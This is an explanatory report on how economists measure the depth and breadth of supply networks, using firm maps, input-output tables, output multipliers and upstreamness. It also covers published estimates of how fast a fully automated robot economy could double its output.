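# Measuring the depth and breadth of industrial supply networks

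## What there is to count in a supply network

A supply network consists of the firms, plants and products that depend on one another for inputs. A company that makes washing machines buys electric motors, the motor maker buys copper wire, the wire maker buys refined copper, and all of them buy machinery, packaging and electricity. Economists study these networks to learn how trouble in one industry reaches another, and manufacturers study them to find out where their own parts come from.

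Automation raises a different question, which is how many different things an economy must be able to do before it can make more of itself. If robots are to build more robots, something must also build the factories that make them and the machines inside those factories.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note from a research organisation, describes a set of factories that collectively copy themselves by making "parts for machines which produce parts for machines", rather than a single robot that copies itself. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that such an economy could double its output roughly every year. That estimate assumes the economy can already make every input it needs, so it does not show how many inputs there are.

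### The basic terms

Manufacturers describe a supplier by its *tier*, meaning its distance from the firm that makes the finished good. Tier 1 sells to that firm directly, and tier 2 sells to tier 1. In the car industry, tier 1 firms deliver whole systems to the carmaker, and the tiers behind them make components and materials (Rolf, Inoue and Lang, 2026, *Agent-Based Disruption Simulation on an Edge-Level Product-Annotated Supply Network*).

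*Depth* is the number of production stages behind a finished good, and *breadth* is the number of different kinds of input. Leaving machinery aside, kitchen foil is deep and narrow, because bauxite is made into alumina, then aluminium, then foil, while a gift hamper is shallow and broad. *Concentration* is how much the supply of an input depends on a few firms, plants or countries, and it can vary while depth and breadth stay the same. For example, two machines may have equally long lists of inputs, but one of them needs a chip that only one plant makes.

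A *capability* is the know-how, equipment and organisation that a firm needs to carry out one kind of production step, though some methods define it more narrowly. *Closure* is the share of what a productive system needs that it can make itself. A *self-expanding robot economy*, in which robots and automated plants make more robots and plants with little or no human labour, needs high but not complete closure, because it can trade for what it lacks.

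People disagree about how much industry a largely self-sufficient core would need. *The economy is a graph not a pipeline*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an automated core of mining and manufacturing that grows on its own and buys a few things, such as semiconductors, from outside. One commenter objected that nearly everything is within three supply links of steel, concrete or copper wire, so a separate core would have to match the economy of a large country. The reply was that most manufacturing today serves consumers, and a core devoted to making machinery could drop much of it. Another commenter asked how diverse the smallest fully closed manufacturing loop would have to be, starting from today's industry, and any answer depends on what one counts.

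### Parts, products, processes and capabilities

Parts and products are easy to confuse. A *part* is one physical piece of a finished object, and the manufacturer's *bill of materials* lists the parts and materials that go into that object. A *product* is a kind of good, as a catalogue or statistical office names it, so thirty identical screws are thirty parts but one product. The number of products depends on who drew up the list. The Harmonized System, which customs offices use to classify all traded goods, has about five thousand headings at its six-digit level. MarkLines, a commercial database of the car industry alone, contains 41,098 product names. Many of those names overlap, and Rolf and colleagues had to compare their meanings to judge which goods could replace which.

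A *production process* is a step that changes or joins materials, such as casting, rolling or welding. A firm can own the equipment for a process and still lack the capability to make a particular product. For example, a steel mill that rolls bar for reinforced concrete may be unable to reach the purity that a bearing maker demands. Statistical offices do not count capabilities, so every attempt to count them starts from something else.

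An invented example of a robot joint shows how much the units differ. It includes only the main ingredients of each input and one main process for each. The joint maker buys a motor, a gearbox, a bearing, a sensor, a housing and lubricant. The table traces these back only to tier 3, so it lists no ingredients for the tier 3 materials.

| Process | Inputs it makes, with their ingredients in brackets |
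|---|---|
| Precision assembly | motor (copper wire, magnet, steel sheet, bearing); gearbox (steel bar, bearing, lubricant); bearing (steel bar, lubricant); sensor (chip, magnet, copper wire) |
| Casting | housing (aluminium) |
| Blending | lubricant (base oil) |
| Wire drawing | copper wire (copper) |
| Rolling | steel sheet (raw steel); steel bar (raw steel) |
| Sintering | magnet (rare-earth alloy) |
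| Chip fabrication | chip (silicon wafer) |
| Electrolysis | aluminium (alumina); copper |
| Furnace melting | raw steel; rare-earth alloy |
| Distillation | base oil (crude oil) |
| Crystal growing | silicon wafer |
| Leaching | alumina |
| Drilling | crude oil |

Listing every input each time it occurs gives six entries in tier 1. Those six need fourteen inputs: four for the motor, three each for the gearbox and the sensor, two for the bearing, and one each for the housing and the lubricant. Those fourteen need sixteen more, for 36 entries in all.

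The 36 entries include only 19 distinct inputs. Lubricant appears five times, at three different tiers. The joint maker, the gearbox maker and the bearing maker all buy it, as do the firms that make the bearings inside the motor and the gearbox. A tier number therefore describes a route through the network, and one product can have several tier numbers.

The 19 distinct inputs are made by 13 different processes. A robot with thirty such joints would raise the count that includes repeats from 36 to 1,080, but the counts of distinct inputs and processes would stay the same. The count with repeats is close to useless for the robot economy, because making a second batch of lubricant requires no new skill.

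The count of processes also depends on how finely they are divided. The table counts copper refining and aluminium smelting as one process, electrolysis, but copper refiners use a warm acid bath and aluminium smelters use molten salt at over 900 °C. An engineer would probably count two processes, which would bring the total to 14. A real gearbox maker also cuts, hardens and grinds the gears before assembly, and a chip plant runs through hundreds of steps. If every step inside the factories were counted, processes would easily outnumber inputs.

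Closure also depends on the unit. An economy that could make everything in the table except the chip and the silicon wafer would have 17 of the 19 inputs, or 89 per cent, and nearly all of the joint by weight, but it could not build the joint.

The choice of unit also changes results in real data. Rolf and colleagues report a simulation by Inoue and Todo of disruptions in Japanese production networks. When the model defined a firm's inputs by industry, about 11 per cent of firms became inactive. When it defined them by product, 23 per cent did, because a firm short of one particular good could no longer substitute another from the same industry.

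### Why depth has no natural end

The joint's steel bar came from a rolling mill, which has its own motors, gearboxes, bearings and lubricant. Most of the joint's first tier therefore appears again one step beyond the table, in the mill. The mill is also made largely of steel, so the network contains loops. Econlib's *The Supply Web* quotes J. Doyne Farmer, a complexity scientist at Oxford, who calls the supply chain a bad metaphor for something "more like a tangled web than a chain".

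Fessina, Tacchella and Zaccaria (2025), in *Product-level value chains from firm data*, tested how far real goods fall into an order from raw to finished. Using the trade records of practically all Italian firms that import or export, they linked an imported good to an exported one wherever a statistically significant number of firms traded that pair, which gave about 5,000 goods and 454,000 links. They then assigned each good a trophic level, a number that ecologists use for an animal's place in the food chain. On their measure of order, where 1 is a clean hierarchy of stages, the network scored 0.15, which is low but higher than random networks of similar structure. They explain the low score by noting that textile fibres and animals sit near the bottom, but producing them takes machinery and packaging. The links are inferred from trade, not taken from recipes, so a few will be spurious.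 This does little harm when looking for loops, since the method picks up the machines that a list of ingredients leaves out.

*Large-scale structure of a nation-wide production network* (2008) reports that 99.0 per cent of about 1.02 million Japanese firms formed a single connected network in 2006, and that this network was "not unidirectional from upstream to downstream". *Hierarchical communities in the walnut structure of the Japanese production network* (2018) describes a later version with 1,066,037 firms and 4,974,802 links. It identifies the largest group of firms in which a path of supply leads from any firm to any other, so that each firm in the group indirectly supplies itself.

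MarkLines data suggest the opposite. Rolf and colleagues found almost no loops in its network of car suppliers, but the database covers little beyond tier 1, so it will miss most of the loops that run through steel mills and machine builders further upstream.

Every measure of depth therefore needs a rule for stopping. The simplest is to stop tracing at a fixed tier, as in the joint example, but then the measured depth is just the tier the analyst chose. A bill of materials leaves out machinery, which breaks most loops but also omits the machines a robot economy would have to reproduce.

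A subtler rule follows the money. McNerney, Savoie and colleagues (2018), in *How production networks amplify economic growth*, trace each dollar that an industry spends back through its suppliers until it reaches a household, typically as wages. The depth $\mathcal{L}_i$ of industry $i$ is then one more than the average depth of what it buys:

$$\mathcal{L}_i = 1 + \sum_j a_{ji}\,\mathcal{L}_j$$

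Here $a_{ji}$ is the share of industry $i$'s spending that goes on good $j$, and payments to households add nothing to the sum. Depth stays finite even when industries buy from each other in a loop, because some of the money goes to households in each round. Suppose steel mills and machine builders buy only from each other and from households, and each spends a share $x$ of its money on the other. Both then have depth $1/(1-x)$, which is 2 when $x$ is one half and 10 when $x$ is nine tenths.

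This rule works less well for robots. Replacing wages with purchases of machines pushes $x$ towards 1, where the formula has no finite answer. Owners would presumably still take profits, so the figure might stay finite, but it would then depend mainly on how much they took and hardly at all on the number of production steps.

Listing each kind of thing once best suits the opening question. The list starts with the robot, then adds its inputs, then the machines that make those inputs, and so on until another round adds nothing new. Loops are helpful under this rule. Without them, tracing inputs backwards would never return to something already listed, and no economy could reproduce its own equipment. The list describes today's methods, though, and a robot economy might need fewer kinds of things.

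### Why no complete map exists

Nobody can yet carry out that procedure on the real economy. *Building an alliance to map global supply networks* (Pichler, Diem and colleagues, 2023) explains why and proposes a remedy. It puts the world economy at more than 300 million firms and an estimated 13 billion supply links. The link count is an extrapolation; *It's high time for alliances to ensure supply chain security*, a news item from Complexity Science Hub, the Vienna institute that led the work, gives an average of 40 domestic suppliers per firm.

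A firm knows its own suppliers and customers but little beyond them, so asking firms about their upper tiers yields limited information. Researchers have mapped networks by hand, but Rolf and colleagues note that this works only for single assemblies, such as the centre console of a car. Commercial databases over-represent large listed companies.

The best records come from value-added tax, which firms charge on their sales to one another. Where the tax office records each transaction, researchers can recover nearly all domestic trade between firms. Of the 170 countries that collect the tax, Pichler and colleagues list eleven where this had happened, among them Belgium, Hungary, Chile and Kenya, as well as several Indian states. According to Complexity Science Hub, Germany, Austria and France record only each firm's total over a period. The United States has no value-added tax.

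National maps also stop at the border. Stefan Thurner, the institute's president and a co-author of the proposal, said in 2023 that nobody had yet joined the networks of any two countries.

Pichler and colleagues proposed starting with the European Union. Member states would collect data on firm-to-firm sales through electronic invoices, then join their national maps using the EU's existing records of trade in goods between members, extended to services. They estimated that this would cover nearly 20 per cent of world GDP. Adding customs data would extend the map to the EU's outside trading partners and cover almost 40 per cent of global trade. Other trading blocs could copy the scheme and link up later.

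They did not expect the whole world to join, because a detailed supply map shows an adversary where to strike. They thought regions on bad terms would not share one in the foreseeable future. Statistical methods would have to fill those gaps, for instance by guessing that two firms trade if they are close together and their products fit.

The EU laid part of the legal groundwork on 11 March 2025, when it adopted new VAT rules (European Commission, *Adoption of the VAT in the Digital Age package*, 2025). Digital reporting will cover cross-border sales between businesses from 1 July 2030, and some member states have until 2035 to align their domestic systems. The rules do not by themselves give researchers access to the data, and even the existing national maps are mostly closed to them.

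A map of firms would still leave out much of the information needed to answer the robot question, because records of who supplies whom seldom name the goods. Even MarkLines, which specialises in one industry's suppliers, names the product on only 12,411 of its 197,077 links, or 6.3 per cent. The rest record only that one firm supplies another.

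## Measuring how deep production runs with input-output tables

Maps of individual firms are incomplete, so most measurements of depth use *input-output tables*, which are coarser. An input-output table combines the purchases of all the firms in each industry to show how much each industry spent on goods and services from every other in a given year. The economist Wassily Leontief introduced these tables in 1936, and nearly all countries now publish them. They cover the whole economy, including small workshops and services, but they do not identify individual firms, and each industry in them covers many products.

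### How statisticians compile a table

Statistical offices use business surveys and censuses, tax records, and trade statistics to fill in two tables. The supply table shows which products each industry makes, and the use table shows which products each industry buys. Extra columns in the use table record *final uses*, which are consumption, investment, exports less imports, and changes in stocks. The supply of each product must equal its use, but the raw figures come from different respondents and rarely agree, so the compilers adjust them until they do.

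Compilers need two tables because industries and products do not match one to one. *Beyond Commodities and Industries* (Jackson, Aroca and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of American petrochemicals in 2002, which made up only 36 per cent of the petrochemical industry's output, while that industry made only 44 per cent of the country's petrochemicals. To get a single table with industries on both sides, compilers have to decide which inputs went into which by-products. They often assume that an industry uses the same mix of inputs for everything it makes.

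Dividing each purchase by the buyer's total output gives a *technical coefficient*:

$$a_{ji} = \frac{Z_{ji}}{Y_i}$$

Here $Z_{ji}$ is what industry $i$ spends in a year on the output of industry $j$, and $Y_i$ is industry $i$'s output, both measured in money. If machine builders sell $500 billion of machines and buy $150 billion of metals, their coefficient for metals is 0.3. The coefficient depends on prices as well as physical quantities. If the price of metals doubles and the price of machines stays the same, the coefficient doubles even though each machine contains no more metal than before.

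### Adding up the rounds of purchases

Take an invented economy with three industries. Each column shows where a dollar of that industry's output goes.

| Paid to | Metals | Machines | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metals | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Machines | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Energy | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Households (wages and profits) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Suppose a household buys one dollar's worth of machines. The machine builder spends 30 cents on metals, 20 on other machines and 10 on energy, so the first round of purchases comes to 60 cents. Its suppliers then spend 15 cents on inputs to make the metals, 12 to make the machines and 3 to produce the energy, so the second round comes to 30 cents. The third comes to 14 cents.

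| Final purchase of $1 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | All later rounds | Output multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metals | 0.500 | 0.220 | 0.102 | 0.048 | 0.022 | 0.019 | 1.91 |
| Machines | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.140 | 0.065 | 0.030 | 0.027 | 2.16 |
| Energy | 0.300 | 0.140 | 0.066 | 0.031 | 0.014 | 0.013 | 1.56 |

The *output multiplier* is the original dollar plus the output from all the rounds, so a dollar of machines requires $2.16 of output across the three industries. The rounds never stop, because machine builders buy machines, but they shrink fast enough for the total to be finite.

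Matrix algebra gives the total in one step. If $A$ is the grid of coefficients without the household row, the first round is $A$, the second is $A^2$ and so on, and the whole series adds up to the *Leontief inverse*:

$$H = I + A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which stands for the original dollar. Each column of $H$ lists everything the economy has to make to deliver one dollar of a final good. The column for machines contains 54 cents of metals, $1.35 of machines and 27 cents of energy. The $1.35 consists of the original dollar, 20 cents of machines that machine builders buy directly, and 15 cents from later rounds, when metal makers, energy firms and other machine builders need machines too.

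The multiplier also equals the average length of the chain, measured by the money-tracing rule described earlier. Of each dollar that machine builders receive, 40 cents reach households in one payment, 30 cents in two and 16 cents in three. Continuing this count gives an average of 2.16 payments.

Real tables capture fewer of these loops than the example does. National accounts treat equipment that lasts for years as investment, which is a final use, so a steel mill's purchase of a rolling stand goes into the same group of columns as a family's purchase of a car. The coefficients for steel include spare parts and repairs but, like a bill of materials, leave out most of the machinery in the mill. Economists can fill this gap by adding a set of coefficients for equipment, as they do when they use tables to calculate how fast an economy could grow.

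### Upstreamness, stages and propagation length

The output multiplier looks back from a good towards its inputs. *Upstreamness* looks forward and measures how far an industry's output is, on average, from its final user. Antràs, Chor and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring the Upstreamness of Production and Trade Flows*, define it as

$$u_i = 1 + \sum_j b_{ij}\,u_j$$

where $b_{ij}$ is the share of industry $i$'s output that industry $j$ buys. An industry that sells only to final users scores 1, and an industry that sells only to such industries scores 2. Thibault Fally, one of the four economists on the paper, had proposed this formula in 2011. Pol Antràs and Davin Chor had separately averaged the positions that an industry's output occupies along its chains, and the joint paper showed that the two methods always give the same number.

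Upstreamness averaged 2.09 across 426 American industries in 2002, or roughly one stage before final use. Cars scored 1.000 and footwear 1.007, since almost all of their output goes straight to final users. Alumina refining scored 3.81, copper smelting 4.36 and petrochemicals 4.65, the highest of all. The ranking was fairly similar across countries. In coarser tables of 41 industries, the American ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with a combined European one and 0.60 with the Czech one.

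Upstreamness depends on what final buyers want, and the output multiplier does not. The three-industry economy shows the difference:

| | Metals | Machines | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output multiplier | 1.91 | 2.16 | 1.56 |
| Upstreamness if final buyers want only machines | 2.83 | 1.47 | 3.19 |
| Upstreamness if final buyers want only energy | 2.99 | 2.79 | 1.28 |

Energy has the shortest chain behind it in every case, but it is the furthest from final use when people buy machines and the closest when they buy energy. Investment counts as a final use, so a machine tool reaches its final user when a factory buys it. This places the makers of industrial equipment closer to the end of production than an engineer would place them.

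Jackson and colleagues argue that the published upstreamness values are wrong. The formula needs sales from one industry to another, but the calculation took its figures from the use table, whose rows are products. Multiplying those coefficients gives a clear answer only if each industry makes all of its own product and nothing else. They report that the error ranges from small to large across industries. Petrochemicals, which top the ranking, clearly show this mismatch between products and industries, so their value of 4.65 is best read as a rough figure. The value for cars should be more reliable, since almost no cars go into other products.

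Fally also proposed an index of how many production stages go into a good. It has the same formula as the output multiplier, so published multipliers can serve as stage counts. In a 2018 draft, McNerney and colleagues computed multipliers from the World Input-Output Database, which links national tables through trade and so covers chains that cross borders. Averaged over 40 countries from 1995 to 2009, the multipliers were 3.63 for transport equipment, 3.55 for electrical and optical equipment, 3.54 for metals, 3.37 for machinery, 2.66 for agriculture and 2.29 for health care.

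These values depend on which payments count as reaching households. McNerney and colleagues say they count all payments to households by default, and they found that counting only wages gave larger multipliers. However, real estate scores 3.30 on their list, the same as textiles, which would be odd if rents counted as household income. The listed values probably count only wages, so they overstate the number of stages compared with the example above.

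*Average propagation length* measures the distance between two particular industries. It is the average number of purchases between a sale by industry $i$ and the output of industry $j$ that depends on it, with each route weighted by its value:

$$\text{APL}_{ij} = \frac{\sum_k k\,(A^k)_{ij}}{\sum_k (A^k)_{ij}}$$

In the example, making a dollar of machines takes 27 cents of energy, counting purchases at every stage of production. Machine builders buy 10 cents of it themselves, their suppliers buy 9 cents, and the suppliers' own suppliers buy about 4 cents. The average distance to machines is 2.19 purchases from energy and 1.83 from metals. Each figure is exactly one less than the industry's upstreamness when final buyers want only machines. Jackson and colleagues note that in 2007 Erik Dietzenbacher and Isidoro Romero published measures nearly identical to upstreamness.

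Propagation length is the most useful of these measures for identifying indirect suppliers. Someone planning robot production could use it to see that machine builders depend on energy mostly through their suppliers. It describes a route between two industries but does not show how many different goods travel along it.

### Longer chains and faster growth

McNerney and colleagues used output multipliers to explain why some prices fall faster than others. Suppose industry B uses only labour and sells to industry A, which buys nothing else. If both become 1 per cent more productive, B's price falls by 1 per cent and A's by 2 per cent, because A also pays less for its input. Over a whole economy, the model predicts that

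$$E[r_i \mid \mathcal{L}_i] = -\bar{\gamma}\,\mathcal{L}_i$$

where $r_i$ is the yearly change in industry $i$'s price relative to wages, $\bar{\gamma}$ is the average yearly rise in productivity and $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the output multiplier. An industry with a multiplier of 3 should see its price fall three times as fast as productivity rises.

To test this, they compared the 1995 multipliers of 35 industries in each of 40 countries, 1,400 in all, with price changes up to 2009. Productivity rose by about 1 per cent a year on average, so the model predicted that prices would fall 1 percentage point a year faster for each extra unit of multiplier. The observed figure was 1.6 points. Part of the difference arose because industries with longer chains also raised their own productivity somewhat faster, which the model does not explain.

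Cheaper inputs lowered prices by an average of 1.65 per cent a year, compared with 1.06 per cent from industries' own improvements, and had the larger effect in 64 per cent of industries. Electrical and optical equipment in China became about 10 per cent cheaper each year, and its suppliers accounted for 6.2 percentage points of that fall.

The multiplier explains 75 per cent of the variation in price changes when industries are averaged in groups of about 45, but it explained only 13 per cent when the 2018 draft used individual industries. Comparing the same industry in different countries is more persuasive, because it removes the general difference between manufacturing and services. The chemical industry, for instance, should improve fastest in the countries where it has the longest chains. The slope had the expected sign in 34 of the 35 industries.

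For a whole country, the model sets growth equal to average productivity growth multiplied by the average output multiplier. Countries' multipliers in 1995 had a correlation of 0.53 with their growth in output per hour between 1995 and 2009. China had an average multiplier of 4.26 and grew by 8.65 per cent a year, while the United States had an average of 2.52 and grew by 1.48 per cent. However, Mexico had a multiplier of 3.19 and grew by only 1.16 per cent, while India had a multiplier of 2.78 and grew by 4.91 per cent.

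With 40 countries, it is hard to separate the effect of long production chains from the effects of other things that fast-growing countries share. In the 2018 draft, investment explained 48 per cent of the differences in growth and the multiplier explained 37 per cent, but the two tended to rise together. When the regression also included 14 standard growth variables, the multiplier was no longer statistically significant. McNerney and colleagues accept that the analysis does not strictly prove causation, but they argue for a causal reading because the forecasts follow from a clear mechanism.

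If the mechanism is right, equipment would get cheaper quickly in an economy of robots with long production chains, since each improvement would benefit everything further down the chain. This applies to the speed of growth once the chains exist, not to how many capabilities it takes to set them up.

### The tables available

Tables with many industries cover few countries. The main ones are:

| Table | Industries | Coverage | Years |
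|---|---|---|---|
| US benchmark tables, Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) | about 400 | United States | every five years, most recently 2017 |
| World Input-Output Database (WIOD), 2016 release | 56 | 43 countries | 2000–2014 |
| OECD Inter-Country Input-Output tables, 2025 edition | 50 | 80 economies | 1995–2022 |
| FIGARO, from the EU statistical office Eurostat, 2026 edition | 64 | EU members and main trading partners | from 2010 |

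The studies above used older editions. The upstreamness values come from the 2002 American table, and McNerney and colleagues used the first release of WIOD, which had 35 industries and 40 countries. WIOD has not had a general update since its 2016 release, so the OECD tables are now the natural choice for comparing many countries.

The latest years of multi-country input-output tables need care, as Liu and Lin (2026) show in *Persistence and Change in National Production Networks*. National tables often appear three or more years after the year they describe. The OECD had 2019 tables for 52 of its 80 economies but 2022 tables for only 20. Its compilers estimate the missing tables from the same country's tables for nearby years or, where those lack industry detail, by starting from the average structure of other countries.

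Liu and Lin rescaled every table so that all industries had equal total sales and purchases, which leaves only the pattern of who buys from whom. The pattern was within 16 per cent of one common average in 88 per cent of country-years without a national table, but in only 3.6 per cent of those with one. In the American entries, for example, the construction industry bought less than 0.1 per cent of its domestic inputs from itself from 1997 to 2021, but 15 per cent in 2022, a year for which the OECD lists no national table for the United States. FIGARO gives 0.03 per cent for 2022.

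These gaps affect multipliers too. When Liu and Lin ranked industries by domestic output multiplier, the OECD and FIGARO rankings had a correlation of about 0.8 from 2010 to 2020, which fell to 0.72 in 2022. A user measuring depth should therefore check the OECD's list of national tables first and treat its two most recent years as provisional.

A country's old input-output table is often a better guide to its current buying pattern than an estimate from similar countries. In the 25 economies with annual tables that Liu and Lin studied, the latest table misplaced 6.6 per cent of the buying pattern after one year and 21.2 per cent after ten. A forecast from the five most similar countries was wrong by 24 to 25 per cent however many years had passed. If American buying patterns change at that average pace, about a fifth of the pattern in the 2017 benchmark would now be out of place, which is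 tolerable for a rough measure of depth. Liu and Lin had to drop mining, refining, machinery and motor vehicles because some countries had no purchases or sales in them to compare, so the result may not hold for the industries that matter most to robots.

### Why a thousand metals change nothing

Even a perfect table would not show how many different things an economy makes. Metals in the three-industry example could be split into a thousand separate metals, with the producers of each spending 20 cents of every dollar on metals, 10 cents on machines and 20 cents on energy. Machine builders would still spend 30 cents on metals and energy firms 10 cents, divided among the thousand in any way. The table would grow from 9 cells to just over a million.

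Each new metal has this multiplier:

$$1 + 0.2 \times 1.91 + 0.1 \times 2.16 + 0.2 \times 1.56 = 1.91$$

That is the same multiplier metals had before, and the multipliers for machines and energy remain 2.16 and 1.56. An economy that makes all thousand metals may need hundreds of extra furnaces, recipes and skills, but money still passes through the same number of producers before it reaches households. The multiplier measures the length of supply chains by value, so it doesn't measure the variety of products in them.

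Merging industries has just as little effect on the average. If households in the example buy $100 of machines and nothing else, total output is $216, of which industries sell $116 to one another. A single industry covering the whole economy would spend 116/216 of its revenue on its own output, so its multiplier would again be 2.16. Fally showed that in any economy without foreign trade, the average multiplier equals total output divided by GDP, however finely the table divides the industries.

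McNerney and colleagues checked this on 2002 data for the United States, although it does trade with other countries. They merged 427 industries step by step into 308, 205, 78, 24, 10 and finally one. The average multiplier changed little over most of that range. This makes it easier to compare countries whose tables differ in detail. It also means the average would be about the same if the table listed every bearing and every grade of steel.

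The published multipliers for individual industries support the same conclusion. The highest on the 2018 list is 3.66, for coke, refined petroleum and nuclear fuel. Electrical and optical equipment, which includes chips, motors and sensors, scores 3.55, food, drink and tobacco 3.44, and machinery 3.37. A planner who used multipliers to decide which industries would be hardest for robots to reproduce would rank oil refining above electronics and food above machinery.

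Depth by value can also change when the work stays the same. Agriculture in the United States has a multiplier close to those of manufacturing because its farms rely heavily on bought inputs. In China, where farms used more labour, agriculture had a lower multiplier, even for many of the same crops. If a carmaker outsources its cleaning, the cleaners' wages pass through one more firm and the car industry's multiplier rises, even if the same people do the same work.

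## What a table of 400 industries leaves out

Input-output tables can also show the fastest rate at which an economy could make copies of itself, if the data include each industry's machines and buildings. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, calculated this rate for the United States in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts. His calculation is the most direct use of these tables to study robots that build robots.

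### How to calculate the fastest growth rate

Suppose robots do all the work and nobody consumes anything, so the economy reinvests its whole output. Each industry's output then has three uses. Industries use some of it up as inputs, some replaces worn-out equipment and buildings, and the rest becomes new equipment and buildings. If every industry grows at the same rate $g$, these uses balance when

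$$(I - A - D)\,x = g\,K\,x$$

Here $x$ lists the output of each industry, and $A$ is the grid of input coefficients from the last section. $K$ records the equipment and buildings each industry needs per dollar of yearly output, and $D$ records how much of that wears out in a year. The left side is what remains of each good after current use and replacement. The right side is what the economy needs to enlarge all its equipment and buildings at the rate $g$. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the largest possible $g$ and the mix of industries that reaches it.

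The three-industry economy from the last section can serve as an example. Suppose each industry needs one dollar's worth of installed machines per dollar of yearly output, and a tenth of those machines wear out each year. The fastest-growing mix then makes $40 of metals and $20 of energy for every $100 of machines:

| | Metals | Machines | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly output | $40 | $100 | $20 |
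| Used up by metal makers | $8 | $4 | $8 |
| Used up by machine builders | $30 | $20 | $10 |
| Used up by energy firms | $2 | $2 | $2 |
| Left over | $0 | $74 | $0 |

The three industries produce $160 a year between them, so they hold $160 of machines and must replace $16 of them each year. Subtracting that from the $74 left over leaves $58 for expansion, a growth rate of 36 per cent a year. Output doubles in 1.9 years if new machines start work at once.

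Binder used the 2017 American benchmark table and kept the 398 headings listed as both an industry and a product. The figures for equipment and buildings come from separate government accounts, which cover only about 70 industries. Each detailed industry therefore gets the figure for its broad industry, so every kind of machine builder is assigned the same amount of equipment per dollar of output.

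He then added two industries, robots and data centres, to replace human workers. In his central estimate, a $30,000 robot body replaces about four full-time workers because it can work almost around the clock. A server that costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, replaces about 130.

### Doubling in about a year

With free labour and plants running as they do today, $g$ is 0.61 a year, and output doubles in 1.1 years. Binder then added costs and delays one at a time. The table gives the resulting doubling times in years, calculated from his growth rates.

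| Included in the calculation | Plants run as today | Plants run around the clock, with normal downtime |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Plus the cost of robots and data centres | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Plus costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Plus delays in building and installation | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Plus household consumption | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Delays matter more as growth speeds up. In an economy that doubles every ten months, a factory that takes two years to build ties up resources that could otherwise have more than doubled. The table assumes average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. The last row uses a standard economic formula for how much people would choose to save, which Binder offers only as an illustration. In his essay's simpler version, an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months.

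The fastest-growing economy has a very different mix of industries from today's. Machinery rises from 1.1 per cent of American output to 17.1 per cent, construction from 4.7 to 19.5, and primary metals from 0.6 to 6.7. Robots make up only 1.4 per cent and data centres 0.5 per cent. These shares are calculated at current prices, and Binder warns that prices would shift a great deal as the economy changed.

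Reaching that mix takes time. The second part of the series starts from the current American economy, grouped into 71 industries, and holds consumption at today's level. Machinery and metals double within months because the country makes so little of them compared with what rapid growth requires. Energy takes 4.3 years to double with plants running as they do today, and another 1.9 years to double again.

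Binder notes that a doubling time of about a year agrees with earlier estimates that assume full automation, including Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*. Because these estimates share that assumption, their agreement is weak confirmation. A better check is the research group Epoch AI's 2025 analysis of humanoid robot components, which worked from the supply chain instead of input-output tables. Binder reports its finding that mature kinds of robots have doubled in number every 10 to 16 months. This supports the estimated pace of robot production but does not test whether the rest of industry could keep up.

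### What the method assumes about variety

Binder explains that the table could in principle have a separate line for every distinct good, measured in tonnes or units. But he writes that "tracking the millions of products produced each year is unrealistic", so he groups them into industries and measures them in dollars.

The calculation therefore allows no substitution between industries. Car makers need steel and electronics in fixed proportions, and extra steel cannot make up for missing electronics. Within one industry, however, any output can replace any other of the same value. The equipment accounts have a single category for metalworking machinery, so the calculation would let a gear maker that needs a grinding machine use a stamping press of the same price.

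The robot does not have a parts list either. Binder estimated its inputs as a weighted average of those of four industries: 40 per cent machinery, 30 per cent electronics, 20 per cent motor vehicles and 10 per cent electrical equipment. He assumed that robot factories use the same equipment as car factories. This is a sensible way to estimate a robot's cost, but the average contains no particular gearbox or bearing, so the calculation cannot show what happens if one is unavailable.

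It also starts with every input available, because all 398 industries already have producers. Binder assumes an economy without foreign trade, so any part that American factories now import counts as something the matching American industry can make.

Splitting the metals industry into a thousand metals with the same recipe, as in the last section, would leave the growth rate in the example at 36 per cent. But if machine builders could not do without one of those metals, and nobody could make it, they would have to stop once stocks ran out, even if they spent only a cent a year on it.

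Dysprosium comes close to being a real case. This rare-earth metal makes up 2 to 4 per cent of the mass of magnets that work at high temperatures. Most dysprosium comes from clays in southern China and Myanmar. The American table groups rare earths with iron, gold, silver and other metal ores under one heading, so the growth calculation treats a dollar of iron ore and a dollar of dysprosium ore as the same thing. Binder discusses dysprosium separately, as a matter of cost. A robot economy could mine 50 to 100 times the mass of dysprosium it needs and throw away or stockpile the other rare earths. Even if everything under that ore heading needed twenty times as much equipment, the growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.64 a year.

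That is a fair estimate for an economy that already has rare-earth mines and separation plants. An economy without them would have to use ferrite magnets, which deliver roughly a tenth of the energy, or motors that need no rare earths. It might manage, but a growth rate does not show how many such substitutions it would need.

A more detailed table makes growth look easier. Assuming labour is free, the growth rate for the United States is 0.57 a year with 71 industries and 0.61 with 398. A coarse table averages industries that need little equipment with others that need a lot, while a finer table lets the economy expand the industries that need less. A count of capabilities would instead make growth look harder as the list got finer, because there would be more things the economy must know how to do.

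The results for other countries point to the same gap. Binder repeated the calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using tables with 45 industries. Germany came last, with a doubling time of 1.8 years, behind Greece and Japan at 1.4 and New Zealand at 1.1. Few people would expect New Zealand to be better able than Germany to reproduce its own machinery. Germany scores badly because its industries hold more equipment and buildings per dollar of output, and the calculation doesn't account for the range of machines it can build.

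### Why Binder thinks the estimate is too low

Binder calls his estimate conservative because it assumes American production methods of 2017, which were designed around human workers and their wages. It also leaves out savings from producing at larger scale and any new technology beyond what automation requires.

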